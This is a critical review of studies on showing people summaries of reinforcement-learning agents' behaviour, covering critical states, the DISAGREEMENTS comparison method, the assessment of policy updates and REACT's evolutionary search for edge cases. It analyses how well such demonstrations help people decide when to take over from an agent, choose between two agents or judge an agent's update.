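The main experiment used two policies, both neural networks trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. The better one was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 timesteps, while the weaker one was trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could not brake. The policies differed more clearly in a few simple traffic situations that only the better one could handle.

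For each policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 timesteps and took the 10% with the highest best-minus-mean scores. They grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters by similarity and showed the most critical state from each. All ten of the better policy's states looked reasonable. The weaker policy's ten states had simpler traffic on average, and in two of them the action did not really matter.

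Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw the critical states, one saw a minute of continuous driving, and one saw randomly chosen states. Everyone rated their trust in both policies and then said, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control from each policy in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

People who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher on every question. The trend was less consistent for people who saw the minute of driving, and people who saw random states rated the two policies about the same. But the evidence that critical states helped people distinguish the policies in their trust ratings was weak (p = 0.1), and follow-up tests found no significant preference for the better policy. The only significant result among the ratings was that participants agreed more with the better policy's critical states than with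 the weaker one's (p = 0.01).

The takeover answers gave a clearer result. How much people distinguished between the policies depended on what they had watched (p = 0.005). Those who had seen critical states were more likely to take over from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while neither of the other groups made a significant distinction. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the paper, the test behind the p = 0.005 treated all 840 answers (60 people, two policies and seven situations) as largely separate observations. But someone who dislikes the weaker policy will probably take over from it in several situations, so one person's answers aren't independent, and the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The experiment also used only one pair of policies, so it can't show how often critical states would reveal the weaker policy in other pairs.

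### Better discrimination, fewer takeovers

People who saw critical states were also less likely than people in the other two groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a success because the demonstrations increased trust while helping people distinguish between the policies. That is a fair reading if people were taking over too often to begin with, as the Pong viewers seem to have done. But the weaker policy failed in two of the seven critical situations. If the general pattern held in those two, the people who had seen that policy's critical states were less likely to take over when they needed to.

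Whether this is a good trade depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the better policy handles all seven situations and the weaker one fails in two. Viewers of ordinary driving take over 60% of the time from both policies. Viewers of critical states take over 30% of the time from the better policy and 45% of the time from the weaker one. (These percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.)

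With ordinary driving, a viewer who faces all 14 cases makes an average of 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 unnecessary takeovers and misses 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 failures. With critical states, the figures are 7 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.45 = 4.35 unnecessary takeovers and 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 missed failures. The critical states therefore prevent 2.85 unnecessary takeovers but add 0.3 missed failures, which is worthwhile only if a missed failure is less than 9.5 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover. A missed failure is probably far worse than that for a car on a motorway, but may not be for a robot arm that occasionally drops a parcel. Viewers who get better at telling policies apart can still have worse results if they also become more willing to leave both in control.

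The experiment can't tell us which case applies, because nobody drove and there were no crashes or unnecessary interventions to count.

### Dangers the agent has not learned

Critical states depend on the agent's own estimates, as highlight reels do, so they can also leave out a danger that the agent never learned to avoid. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) describes a driving agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. A separate neural network generated images of situations in which the agent expected a low return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. It ran over pedestrians when they moved it to a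 simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones.

A made-up example shows how far off the score can be. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, and the agent gives Q-values of 10 to driving on, 9 to braking, and 9.5 each to swerving left and swerving right. The mean is 9.5, so the best-minus-mean score is only 0.5, and the state will not appear in any selection of critical states. If the true value of driving on is −50 and the other values are correct, the best action is worth 9.5 and the mean is −5.5, so the score should have been 15. The same error that makes the agent drive on also keeps the state out of the demonstration.

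Measuring the harm from mistakes in a simulator, instead of relying on the agent's own outputs, does not fully solve the problem. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines "true criticality" as the drop in return when random actions replace the agent's own for a number of steps. In the pedestrian example, the agent's action is worth −50 and a random one −5.5 on average, so the drop is −44.5. Acting at random would improve the return, so the state counts as the opposite of critical. Grushin and colleagues recognise that their measure is low when the agent's own action is the mistake. They considered comparing with the best possible policy instead, but anyone who had that policy would have little need for the agent.

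Grushin and colleagues also tested how well the agents' own estimates identify dangerous moments in Beamrider, a shooting game. For one agent, the score was the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. For another, which outputs probabilities, it was the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities. Just before the agent died, the score was among its highest 5% in 22% of cases for the first agent and 47% for the second. An uninformative score would be that high in about 5% of cases, so both scores are informative. But selecting only the top 5% of moments would miss those just before 78% and 53% of the deaths. In some of these cases, the agent may already have been in a position where no action could save it. They suggest that a person could supervise only the selected moments, but they leave a study with real users to future work.

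### Why viewers miss what is absent

Huang and colleagues rely on the viewer to handle dangers the agent has not learned to recognise. If the viewer considers a situation critical and the demonstration contained nothing like it, the viewer should take control at once. To do this, the viewer has to work out from ten examples what the agent's estimates would be in a situation that none of them shows.

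Even an attentive viewer can't be sure why a situation is missing from the pictures. In the driving study, each set of ten pictures represented 1,000 high-scoring states, so the situation could be among the 990 that viewers did not see. It might also not have come up during the 10,000 recorded timesteps, or it might have come up and received a low score because the agent had not learned the danger. Only the last case is a false negative, and viewers can't distinguish it from the other two by looking at the ten pictures.

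People also tend not to look for gaps in their information. In an experiment unrelated to AI, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an article about a school that was running out of water and asked whether it should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging and three against, while others read only one side. Those who read one side rated their information as just as adequate as those who read both, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). When some of them later read the missing arguments, they recommended a merger about as often as people who had read both sides from the start.

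Alerting people to missing information can help, according to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, but it requires someone to alert them. The Pong participants had some help of this kind, because a few minutes before they saw the policy they had judged six situations that included the type missing from one group's set. The missing state still did not significantly lower that group's ratings. A passenger who has not just considered a list of dangerous situations is likely to be worse at noticing that one is missing.

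Huang and colleagues accept that their method demands a lot of users, who must know the task well and generalise correctly from what they see. They suggest working out how people generalise and then showing them more states, critical or not, to correct their misunderstandings. A simpler option is to ask people which situations they consider critical, put the agent in those situations and show what it does. The choice of situations would then not depend on what the agent has learned, but it would still miss dangers that the agent had not learned to recognise and the person had not thought of.

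### A good policy with odd critical states

Huang and colleagues leave open whether a person who knows the task should trust a policy that performs very well in its training environment but has critical states that make no sense to that person. They suspect the person should not, because odd critical states suggest that the policy has failed to learn something basic and will go wrong in situations outside its training.

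One of Grushin and colleagues' Pong agents averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a maximum of 21, even though its estimates seemed to understate the importance of some situations. This apparently did little harm in ordinary games. An agent with badly wrong Q-values can still choose the right action as long as that action has the highest value, but a critical-state score depends on the values of all the actions. Odd critical states are therefore a reason to test a policy in unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that it will fail there.

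Sensible critical states do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) come close to a replication by testing critical states with new viewers, but they measured prediction instead of trust. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid, and it did well from there. Two groups of participants watched ten episodes that started in this room. One group's episodes were chosen at random, and the other's were chosen because they contained the agent's lowest-entropy states. A third group saw the agent start from places all over the grid. Participants then saw the agent begin in a different room, where it usually failed, and picked its real behaviour from three videos.

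Guessing would have given 33.3% correct answers, but participants who had seen critical states got only 14.6% right, and those who had seen random episodes got 4%. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Participants who had seen the varied starting points got 36.4% right, which was significantly better than the other two groups but only slightly above chance. Each group had only ten people. In a separate task, where participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail, the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

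None of the critical-state episodes included the room where the test took place, so the low score is weak evidence about whether critical states help people understand an agent in the conditions it was trained in. It does suggest that people will apply what they learn from critical states to conditions where it no longer holds.

### Deciding when to stop an agent

When a person should step in is also a legal question. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Act does not say who may order a halt or on what evidence. A passenger who has seen ten critical states has some evidence, but the studies above leave it unclear whether it is good enough to justify a halt.

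In practice, people also take precautions before they need to intervene. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software. The developers monitored the agents as they worked and reviewed the results afterwards, but they also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. Someone who sees in a demonstration that a car handles one kind of road badly could likewise keep it off that road, which is easier than grabbing the wheel in time.

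Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed demonstrations to help people decide when to take over from an agent. In their model, a person can take control for a fixed number of steps at a fixed penalty. To choose what to show, they train a simple program to imitate the agent from a small set of recorded episodes and test how well it predicts the agent's actions in other recordings. A search algorithm looks for the set that gives the best predictions. This method needs only the agent's observed states and actions, so the demonstrations can include a dangerous habit even if the agent's Q-values don't reflect the danger, provided that the habit appears in the recordings.

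Menkes and colleagues tested their method with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but could only accelerate, or only slow down, in the leftmost lane. After watching five episodes, 160 participants saw pairs of traffic scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those shown high-scoring sets of episodes chose correctly more often than those shown low-scoring sets (p = 0.02). Because participants had to choose one scene from each pair, the study measures whether they could tell where the agent needed help, without the general reluctance to intervene that complicates Huang and colleagues' result. High-scoring sets were compared only with low-scoring ones, so the study does not show that the method works better than critical states or ordinary footage.

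The pilot study also found that collisions distort what people learn. Participants saw examples of an agent's behaviour and then had to pick out that agent from others that behaved quite differently. If the examples included a collision, they tended to pick an agent that collided, even when its speed and lane changes did not match the examples.

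## Choosing between two agents, or between an agent and its update

Highlight reels and critical states show one agent at a time. To choose between two agents, a person must compare two separate sets of clips, which is hard when two good agents act alike at their critical moments. If the reels show different situations, the viewer sees how only one of the agents acts in each.

Amitai and Amir designed the DISAGREEMENTS method to help people choose between two agents. It puts both agents in the same situation and shows what each does next. Demonstrations like these are contrastive, meaning they show one policy's behaviour against another's. They can also show what an update has changed, since the old and new versions of an agent are two policies for the same task.

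### Finding where two agents part

DISAGREEMENTS lets one agent play and checks in every state which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the second agent take over for a fixed number of steps. It then returns the simulator to the saved state, and the first agent continues. After ten episodes the agents swap roles, because the first agent's actions determine which states are compared.

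Many disagreements hardly matter. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. The algorithm therefore scores each disagreement by how much the ends of the two paths differ in value,

importance = | V(s₁) − V(s₂) |,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two agents reach after the same number of steps. V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is. Each estimate is the agent's highest Q-value in that state, rescaled so that the lowest Q-value the agent gives anywhere becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Without the rescaling, an agent with Q-values in the thousands would drown out one whose values stay below ten.

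Suppose the first agent's path ends in a state that the two agents rate at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second agent's path ends in one that they rate at 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the disagreement scores 1.0. The two overtaking cars end in the same state, so their disagreement scores 0. The algorithm keeps the five highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much. The video shows both agents at once, so the viewer can see their paths diverge.

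Because the method adds the two agents' estimates, it can miss moments when the agents have different priorities. Suppose each agent rates the end of its own path at 0.9 and the end of the other's at 0.3. Both paths then total 1.2, and the disagreement scores 0. The method favours moments when both agents rate the same path higher, which suits a viewer who wants to know which agent makes more mistakes. It may be less useful to someone choosing between a fast self-driving car and a cautious one, though Amitai and Amir have such a buyer in mind.

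The rescaling can also go wrong when rarely tried actions have arbitrarily low Q-values, as they did for Huber and colleagues' agents. If an agent's values lie between 0 and 50 except for a single −950, rescaling puts all the others between 0.95 and 1, and that agent's estimates then barely affect which clips the viewer sees.

### Frogger and motorway driving

In the first experiment, 74 Mechanical Turk workers compared agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average. An agent with half as much training scored 50,000, and one that was worse at seeing approaching cars scored 55,000. Participants judged all three pairs of agents, using either DISAGREEMENTS videos or highlight reels, and earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

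People who watched disagreements chose the better agent more often than people who watched highlights in every pair (p < 0.0001 for both pairs that included the best agent and p = 0.018 for the third). The effect sizes that Amitai and Amir report correspond to differences of about 49 percentage points for each pair with the best agent and 24 points for the third. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, people who watched highlights were right at most about 51% of the time when the best agent was in the pair. They did no better than guessing, although that agent scored at least twice as much as its rivals.

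Their comments suggest that a single clip misled them. In the best agent's reel, the frog hopped back and forth between logs, which viewers took for indecision. Amitai and Amir had checked beforehand that highlights work for Frogger agents that differ substantially in skill, so this reel may have been unlucky. It was used in two of the three comparisons. The small p-values suggest that other viewers of the same reel would probably make the same mistake, but they don't show how often the algorithm produces such a reel.

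Participants who watched DISAGREEMENTS videos also saw each agent in ten clips instead of five, because both groups watched two videos of five clips but each DISAGREEMENTS video showed both agents. These videos ran more slowly to help people follow two frogs at once. Some of the advantage may come from the extra clips and slower playback. Comparison with a group that watched ten highlights of each agent at the same speed would have shown how much.

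In the second experiment, 45 people judged agents' priorities in a motorway simulation. One agent was rewarded for driving fast in the right-hand lane, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and a third for driving fast with a clear road ahead. Using each method, participants compared two pairs of agents and said which agent in each pair showed a certain trait more strongly.

People answered better with disagreements than with highlights for the fast-lane agent and the distance-keeping agent (p = 0.014), but mostly because the distance-keeping agent's highlight reel happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. This made it look as if the agent preferred that lane. Chance also hurt DISAGREEMENTS, because in some of its clips the agent that preferred a clear road had no cars in its lane, so it drove faster than the other agent and seemed to give less priority to keeping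 its distance. For that pair, people did somewhat worse with disagreements than with highlights, though not significantly (p = 0.187).

Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as highlights for showing how agents differ. The results depend too heavily on a few clips to establish that. The scoring formula may also have put the method at a disadvantage here, because these agents were rewarded for different things and the formula can give such differences a low score.

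Neither experiment found a significant difference between the methods in participants' satisfaction or confidence, and most people in the second said both methods were equally helpful. So in Frogger, people who chose far better agents were no more satisfied with what they had watched.

### Mistakes that both agents make

A summary of disagreements leaves out every mistake that the two agents share. Two agents trained like Rupprecht and colleagues' car, which ran over pedestrians, might both drive on when someone steps into the road. They would not disagree, so the summary could not include a clip of the scene, however many episodes the algorithm ran. This matters especially for updates, because a new version that starts from the old one is likely to keep its mistakes. Someone comparing the two would see what had changed and could easily assume the rest was fine.

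Like HIGHLIGHTS, the method needs access to Q-values, but from both agents. It also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so a customer choosing between cars from competing firms could not use it.

Contrast may also be less useful to people who want to predict an agent. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with written explanations instead of videos. About 50 people read an agent's policy for moving through a maze, written as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the contrastive version, some branches ended with "same as Alice", which referred to a simple rule that participants had memorised. Participants then predicted what the agent would do in a given square.

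When the complete tree was the same size as the contrastive one or smaller, people found it easier or answered faster. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, there was no significant difference, perhaps because people using it also had to recall Alice's rule. Viewers of a DISAGREEMENTS video see both policies, so they don't have to recall one. But their task was to choose an agent, and their better choices in Frogger don't show that they could predict what either agent would do next.

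### Judging an agent after correcting it

After Tesla released a new test version of its driving software in September 2023, one driver had to intervene to avoid a crash when the car swerved toward the central barrier at high speed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) describe this case in *What Lies Beneath?* and ask whether people notice when the AI model inside a product changes. They studied a facial recognition tool for identifying people in old photographs and found that users had trouble noticing a change of model if nobody told them about it.

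Users usually know about an update if their own feedback caused it, but they may assume that it worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether demonstrations could help people check this. The 280 participants, recruited online, trained an agent to collect coloured balls on a small board. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. An agent that collected two blue balls and a green one in 20 steps, without touching lava, would score 4 + 4 + 2 − (20 × 0.1) = 8.

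In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system used these corrections to choose among six policies trained in advance, not to retrain the agent. The policies differed in which balls they favoured and how strongly they avoided lava. After each round, the system proposed whichever policy close to the current one agreed most with the participant's corrections so far.

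Three groups then saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on a contrasting board, chosen because the two policies' scores differed most there. Before the comparison, Solomon and colleagues told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. For a control group, the system installed every update automatically and showed only a message that the agent had changed.

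Solomon and colleagues marked each choice in two ways. A general judgement was correct if the chosen policy had the better average score over a fixed set of 18 boards. A local judgement was correct if it had the better score on the board the participant had corrected. The correct answers can differ, because an update can fix the problem the participant pointed out and cause new ones elsewhere.

People made better general judgements with the contrasting board than with the same board (p = 0.003) or a random board (p < 0.0001). The difference came mostly from harmful updates, which people judged correctly 72.7% of the time with the contrasting board and 42.0% with the same board (p = 0.0002). The same board was better for local judgements. People judged helpful updates correctly 89.8% of the time with the same board, compared with 77.7% with the contrasting board (p = 0.004).

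The percentages for harmful updates and the published test statistic are consistent with 56 correct judgements out of 77 in one group and 29 out of 69 in the other. The sample is modest, and some participants may have contributed several judgements that were not independent. But the groups had 73 and 62 people, so each person made only about one of these judgements on average, and the problem is smaller than in Huang and colleagues' driving study. The groups also did not judge identical updates, because each proposal depended on the participant's corrections and earlier choices. Even so, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

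The contrasting group was better than the same-board group at telling helpful updates from harmful ones. Its members did not get better at rejecting harmful updates simply by becoming suspicious of all updates, since their general judgements of helpful updates were also slightly better. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the contrasting board reduced discrimination loss.

How useful this is depends on how common harmful updates are. In the control group, 65% of updates improved the average score over the 18 boards, so someone who accepted every update would be right about 65 times in 100. If the contrasting board lets a person catch 72.7% of the 35 harmful updates, that adds about 25 correct judgements, which is a net gain unless the person also rejects more than 25 of the 65 good ones. With the same board, the gain is about 15, so fewer mistakes about good updates would cancel it. If only 5 updates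 in 100 were harmful, the gains would shrink to about 4 and 2, and accepting everything could easily be the better rule. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be wrong if a bad update could make a car swerve.

### Do people assume that updates help?

Solomon and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people tend to assume their feedback has improved the agent, and that the contrasting board counteracts this bias. They draw on older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces even when it is wrong. The same-board group did accept 58% of the harmful updates, despite being warned that updates could make the agent worse.

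But these participants may have accepted harmful updates because of what they saw. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the corrected board but only 65% improved the average over all boards, so some updates looked good on the corrected board and were bad overall. A person who accepted an update after seeing the agent improve on the corrected board was reasoning correctly from unrepresentative evidence, which explains the mistake without any assumption about feedback.

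To measure the bias, researchers would have to ask people about an update before showing them anything. The control group could have provided this measurement, but its members made no choices. Since 65% of updates help, expecting an update to help is a mistake only if people expect it much more often than that, or keep expecting it after seeing the agent do worse.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), an earlier experiment, found that giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system, which suggests that it does not always make them optimistic. Participants also rated how much the system had changed over several rounds. Those who saw its accuracy fall gave lower ratings than those who saw it stay constant (p < 0.05), and whether they had interacted with the system made no significant difference to these ratings. So people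 can notice when a system gets worse, even if they helped to train it.

The same ratings are consistent with a weaker version of the bias. Ratings for rising and constant accuracy differed by 1.37 standard deviations, but those for constant and falling accuracy differed by only 0.50. People may therefore notice improvement more readily than decline. If so, a demonstration that makes a decline obvious would be useful, whether people miss declines because they are optimistic or because the evidence is weak.

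### Better agents and more delegation

After the five rounds, participants could play the next game themselves or let their agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. They also rated the agent's skill against their own from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal. Solomon and colleagues take the results as evidence that the contrasting board helped participants calibrate their trust better.

People who had seen contrasting boards ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the control group (p < 0.0001). The 1.66-point lead over the control group exaggerates the benefit of seeing a contrasting board, because the control group could not refuse a bad update. The random-board group could, and it scored 0.91 points more than the control group. The contrasting group's 0.75-point lead over the random-board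 group is therefore a better estimate of the benefit of choosing a board well rather than at random. Solomon and colleagues say that the contrasting group's final agents also did better than the same-board group's, but they report no test of this difference.

Delegation was highest in the contrasting group. The test statistics imply that it was about 16 percentage points higher than in the random-board group (p = 0.02), 13 points higher than in the same-board group (p = 0.068) and 12 points higher than in the control group (p = 0.078). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values about twice as large, so only the comparison with the random-board group would be significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for three comparisons.

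Even a clear increase in delegation would not show better calibration, because whether participants should have delegated here depended on how well they played themselves. Someone who scores 12 alone should keep playing even if their agent averages 10, while someone who scores 6 should delegate to a worse agent that averages 8.

On average, participants in every group rated the agent below themselves, and Solomon and colleagues had deliberately made the agents' mistakes easy to spot. If most participants really were better players, the extra delegation may have cost them money. A direct test of calibration would compare each person's score with their agent's and check whether people delegated when the agent was better.

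The best evidence for calibration is that, in the contrasting group, people who delegated had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006), as one would expect if they could tell how good their agents were. But participants were not randomly assigned to delegate or play. Careful participants may have given better corrections, which led to better agents, and may also have been more willing to let an agent play after putting so much work into it. They would then have delegated more even if they had learned nothing about the agent's quality from the demonstrations.

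The other groups showed no significant difference between people who delegated and people who didn't. This does not prove that the contrasting board was responsible, because a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true difference between the groups is small. Solomon and colleagues would have needed to test whether the link between agent quality and delegation was stronger in the contrasting group than in the others.

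The skill ratings have a similar weakness. The contrasting group rated its agents 3.64 on average, compared with 3.09 in the control group (p = 0.014) and 3.13 in the same-board group (p = 0.026), again on one-sided tests. The contrasting group's agents were better than the control group's, so they deserved the higher rating. Without evidence that they were also better than the same-board group's agents, it is unclear whether the contrasting group overrated its agents or the same-board group underrated its own.

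Participants reported similar satisfaction with the demonstrations in all three groups that saw them (4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrasting board and 4.61 for a random board). They rated the same board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 for the contrasting board, p = 0.042). It probably was better for this, since they could check whether the agent had stopped making the mistakes they had marked. But as with Septon and colleagues' bar charts, the ratings did not reflect the better method's advantage, which in this study appeared when updates were harmful.

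### Choosing the board without the right scoring rule

The system found each contrasting board by calculating both policies' scores with the true scoring rule, which participants had learned and which determined the correct choices. Outside an experiment, a developer who had this rule could calculate which policy was better on average without asking anyone. People's judgement is most useful when the rule is incomplete or wrong, and Solomon and colleagues give faulty reward rules as a main reason updates fail.

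Suppose the developer's rule has no penalty for lava. On one board, the new policy saves 10 steps by crossing three lava tiles. Its true score changes by 1 − 9 = −8, but the developer's rule counts only the 1 point gained from the saved steps. On another board, the new policy collects one more blue ball, which adds 4 points under both rules. The true rule would select the lava board, showing the viewer the damage. But the developer's rule, whose missing penalty made the update harmful, would select the board with the extra ball, so the viewer would see an improvement.

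A method like DISAGREEMENTS uses the agents' own Q-values instead of a scoring rule, but these have the same weakness if the agents learned from the faulty rule. Another option is to choose boards where the two policies move most differently, whatever the effect on the score. Viewers would then have to watch more differences that don't matter, but they could see a detour through lava even if it didn't count as bad under the rule or the agents' Q-values.

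Even with the right rule, one board can be misleading. An update that gains 4 points on one board and loses half a point on each of the other 17 lowers the average by a quarter of a point, yet the contrasting board would show the gain. The contrasting group misjudged 27.3% of harmful updates, and some of those may have been like this. A single extreme board can't show how common such a result is. Showing a few more boards, along with the number on which each policy did better, would provide part of that information.

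The experiment's updates were probably also easier to judge than real ones. Each replaced one finished policy with another that had noticeably different preferences, whereas further training can change an agent in small ways across many situations.

The finding about harmful updates has since recurred in a second environment, the arcade game FruitBot. *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon's abstract for a May 2026 talk at the Technion, describes this experiment alongside the gridworld one. In both, contrasting demonstrations helped people judge whether an update had improved the agent in new situations, mainly when the update had made the agent worse. Showing the same situation again was better for checking a particular correction.

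The abstract also reports that both kinds of demonstration led to better final agents than random situations or no demonstration, so the contrasting board's advantage over the same board in general judgements did not clearly lead to better final agents. The abstract does not repeat the claim about calibrated trust. Solomon and colleagues had already suggested showing people both boards, one to check the correction they asked for and one to look for damage elsewhere, but left the combination for later work.

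## The REACT method's search for edge cases

Highlight reels and critical states can include only situations that came up while the agent was running. They also rank those situations by the agent's own estimates, so they tend to leave out dangers the agent has not learned. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, try to avoid both limits by changing where the agent starts. Their algorithm searches for starting positions that lead to varied behaviour and shows the whole episode from each one. It chooses these positions by where the agent goes and how probable its actions were, rather than by rewards or Q-values. The demonstrations can therefore include an agent that walks into a hole because it never learned that holes are dangerous.

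REACT stands for Revealing Evolutionary Action Consequence Trajectories, where a trajectory is the agent's path through an episode. Altmann and colleagues extended the work in 2025 with more comparisons and a score for the quality of the demonstrations.

### Breeding starting positions

REACT is an evolutionary algorithm that improves a small population of candidates over many rounds by altering and combining the best ones. Each candidate is a starting position written as a string of bits. On the 11 by 11 gridworld, which has 9 rows and 9 columns inside its walls, six bits encode the row and six encode the column.

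Six bits give a whole number from 0 to 63. The algorithm divides this number by 64, multiplies the result by 9 and rounds down. The string 101101 stands for 45, and 45/64 × 9 is about 6.3, so the agent starts in row 6, counting from 0. Four bits would be enough to name nine rows, but some rows would be twice as likely to come up as others because they would have two codes instead of one. With six bits, no row is more than about 1.14 times as likely as another.

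The algorithm begins with ten random starting positions, runs the policy from each and scores the paths. It then makes new positions by crossover and mutation. Crossover joins the first part of one string to the rest of another, so a child can inherit its row from one parent and its column from the other. Mutation flips a single bit. Flipping the first bit of 101101 gives 13, which moves the agent from row 6 to row 1, while flipping the last bit gives 44, which is still in row 6. The algorithm runs the policy from the new positions, scores those paths and keeps the ten best from the old and new sets combined. After 40 generations, the viewer sees the ten remaining episodes.

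With the settings Altmann and colleagues chose, each generation adds about 13 new positions, so the search takes more than 500 runs. The board has only 81 starting squares, so with that many runs a developer could test the agent six times from every square and find out exactly where it fails. The gridworld is only a test case, however. Altmann and colleagues expect the search to be worthwhile when there is more to vary, such as the position of the target or the layout of the board, because random sampling would then cover too few of the possible situations.

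### How REACT scores a path

The score has three ingredients. Local diversity is the share of the board that a path τ covers:

D_l(τ) = different positions visited / positions on the board.

Certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

C(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ π(a|s),

where |τ| is the length of the path. Global diversity measures how far the path lies from the most similar path τ′ already in the set:

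D_g(τ) = min δ(τ, τ′) / d_max.

The algorithm calculates δ by finding the distance from each position on either path to the nearest position on the other, then averaging these distances. It divides the average by d_max, the greatest possible distance on the board, to keep δ between 0 and 1.

The joint fitness, which decides which paths survive, is

F(τ) = D_g(τ) + min √[ (D_l(τ) − D_l(τ′))² + (C(τ) − C(τ′))² ].

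The second term is small if some other path covers about as much of the board with about the same certainty.

Suppose an agent must reach a target in the top right corner of a 3 by 3 board. On path A, it starts in the top left corner and moves right along the top row to the target. On path B, it starts in the bottom right corner and moves up to the target. On path C, it starts in the bottom left corner and never moves. The certainty is 0.9 on paths A and B and 0.6 on path C.

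| Path | Local diversity | Certainty | Global diversity | Joint fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, along the top row | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B, up the right column | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C, stuck in the corner | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

The failure has by far the highest fitness, although the formula contains no reward. The agent is stuck far from the other paths and is less certain than in the other runs. Failures will often stand out in this way when most runs succeed.

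The formula rewards paths for differing from the others, whereas Altmann and colleagues describe low certainty itself as desirable because it exposes hesitation. A confident path among nine hesitant ones gains as much as a hesitant path among nine confident ones. The distance δ also ignores direction. If one path crosses the board to the target, and another starts beside the target and moves away over the same squares, δ between them is almost zero, though one agent succeeds and the other may not.

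### Results on two grids and a robot arm

For the first test, Altmann and colleagues stopped training after 35,000 steps, when the agent had just begun to reach the target reliably, so that it would still have weaknesses to find. From its usual starting square, the agent took 16 steps and got a return of 34. Random starting squares mostly produced successful runs as well. The starting squares REACT chose gave a more even spread of returns and included failures that random selection did not always find, such as the agent standing still.

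The second test used the harder version of the board, with holes. This agent, trained for 150,000 steps, succeeded from its usual starting square but fell into a hole when started from some of REACT's squares. REACT's squares produced only a slightly wider range of returns than random squares did.

In the 2025 extension, Altmann and colleagues compared the methods by a score they call fidelity, where higher is meant to be better. Besides the two grids, they used a robot arm that has 50 steps to bring its gripper to a target and loses a point for every step the gripper is more than 0.05 units away. They tested the arm's policy after 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 training steps.

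| Task and training steps | REACT | Random starts | Search for high fidelity | Training start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grid, 35,000 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 | 2.13 | 1.49 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 | 1.37 | 1.68 | 2.49 | 0 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 |

REACT scored about twice as high as random starts on the flat grid and eight times as high for the barely trained arm. Its advantage on the arm disappeared with more training. At 100,000 and 150,000 steps, it scored slightly below random starts, though the margins of error overlap.

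The comparison with random starts is also uneven. The random set consists of the ten positions REACT begins with, so it requires only ten runs, while REACT's set requires over 500. A fairer comparison would draw 500 random positions and keep the ten that differ most. Part of REACT's lead on the grids may come from having more positions to choose from rather than from evolving them.

The three-part joint fitness also isn't clearly better than global diversity alone, which did slightly better on the flat grid and for the arm at 50,000 steps, but slightly worse on the grid with holes.

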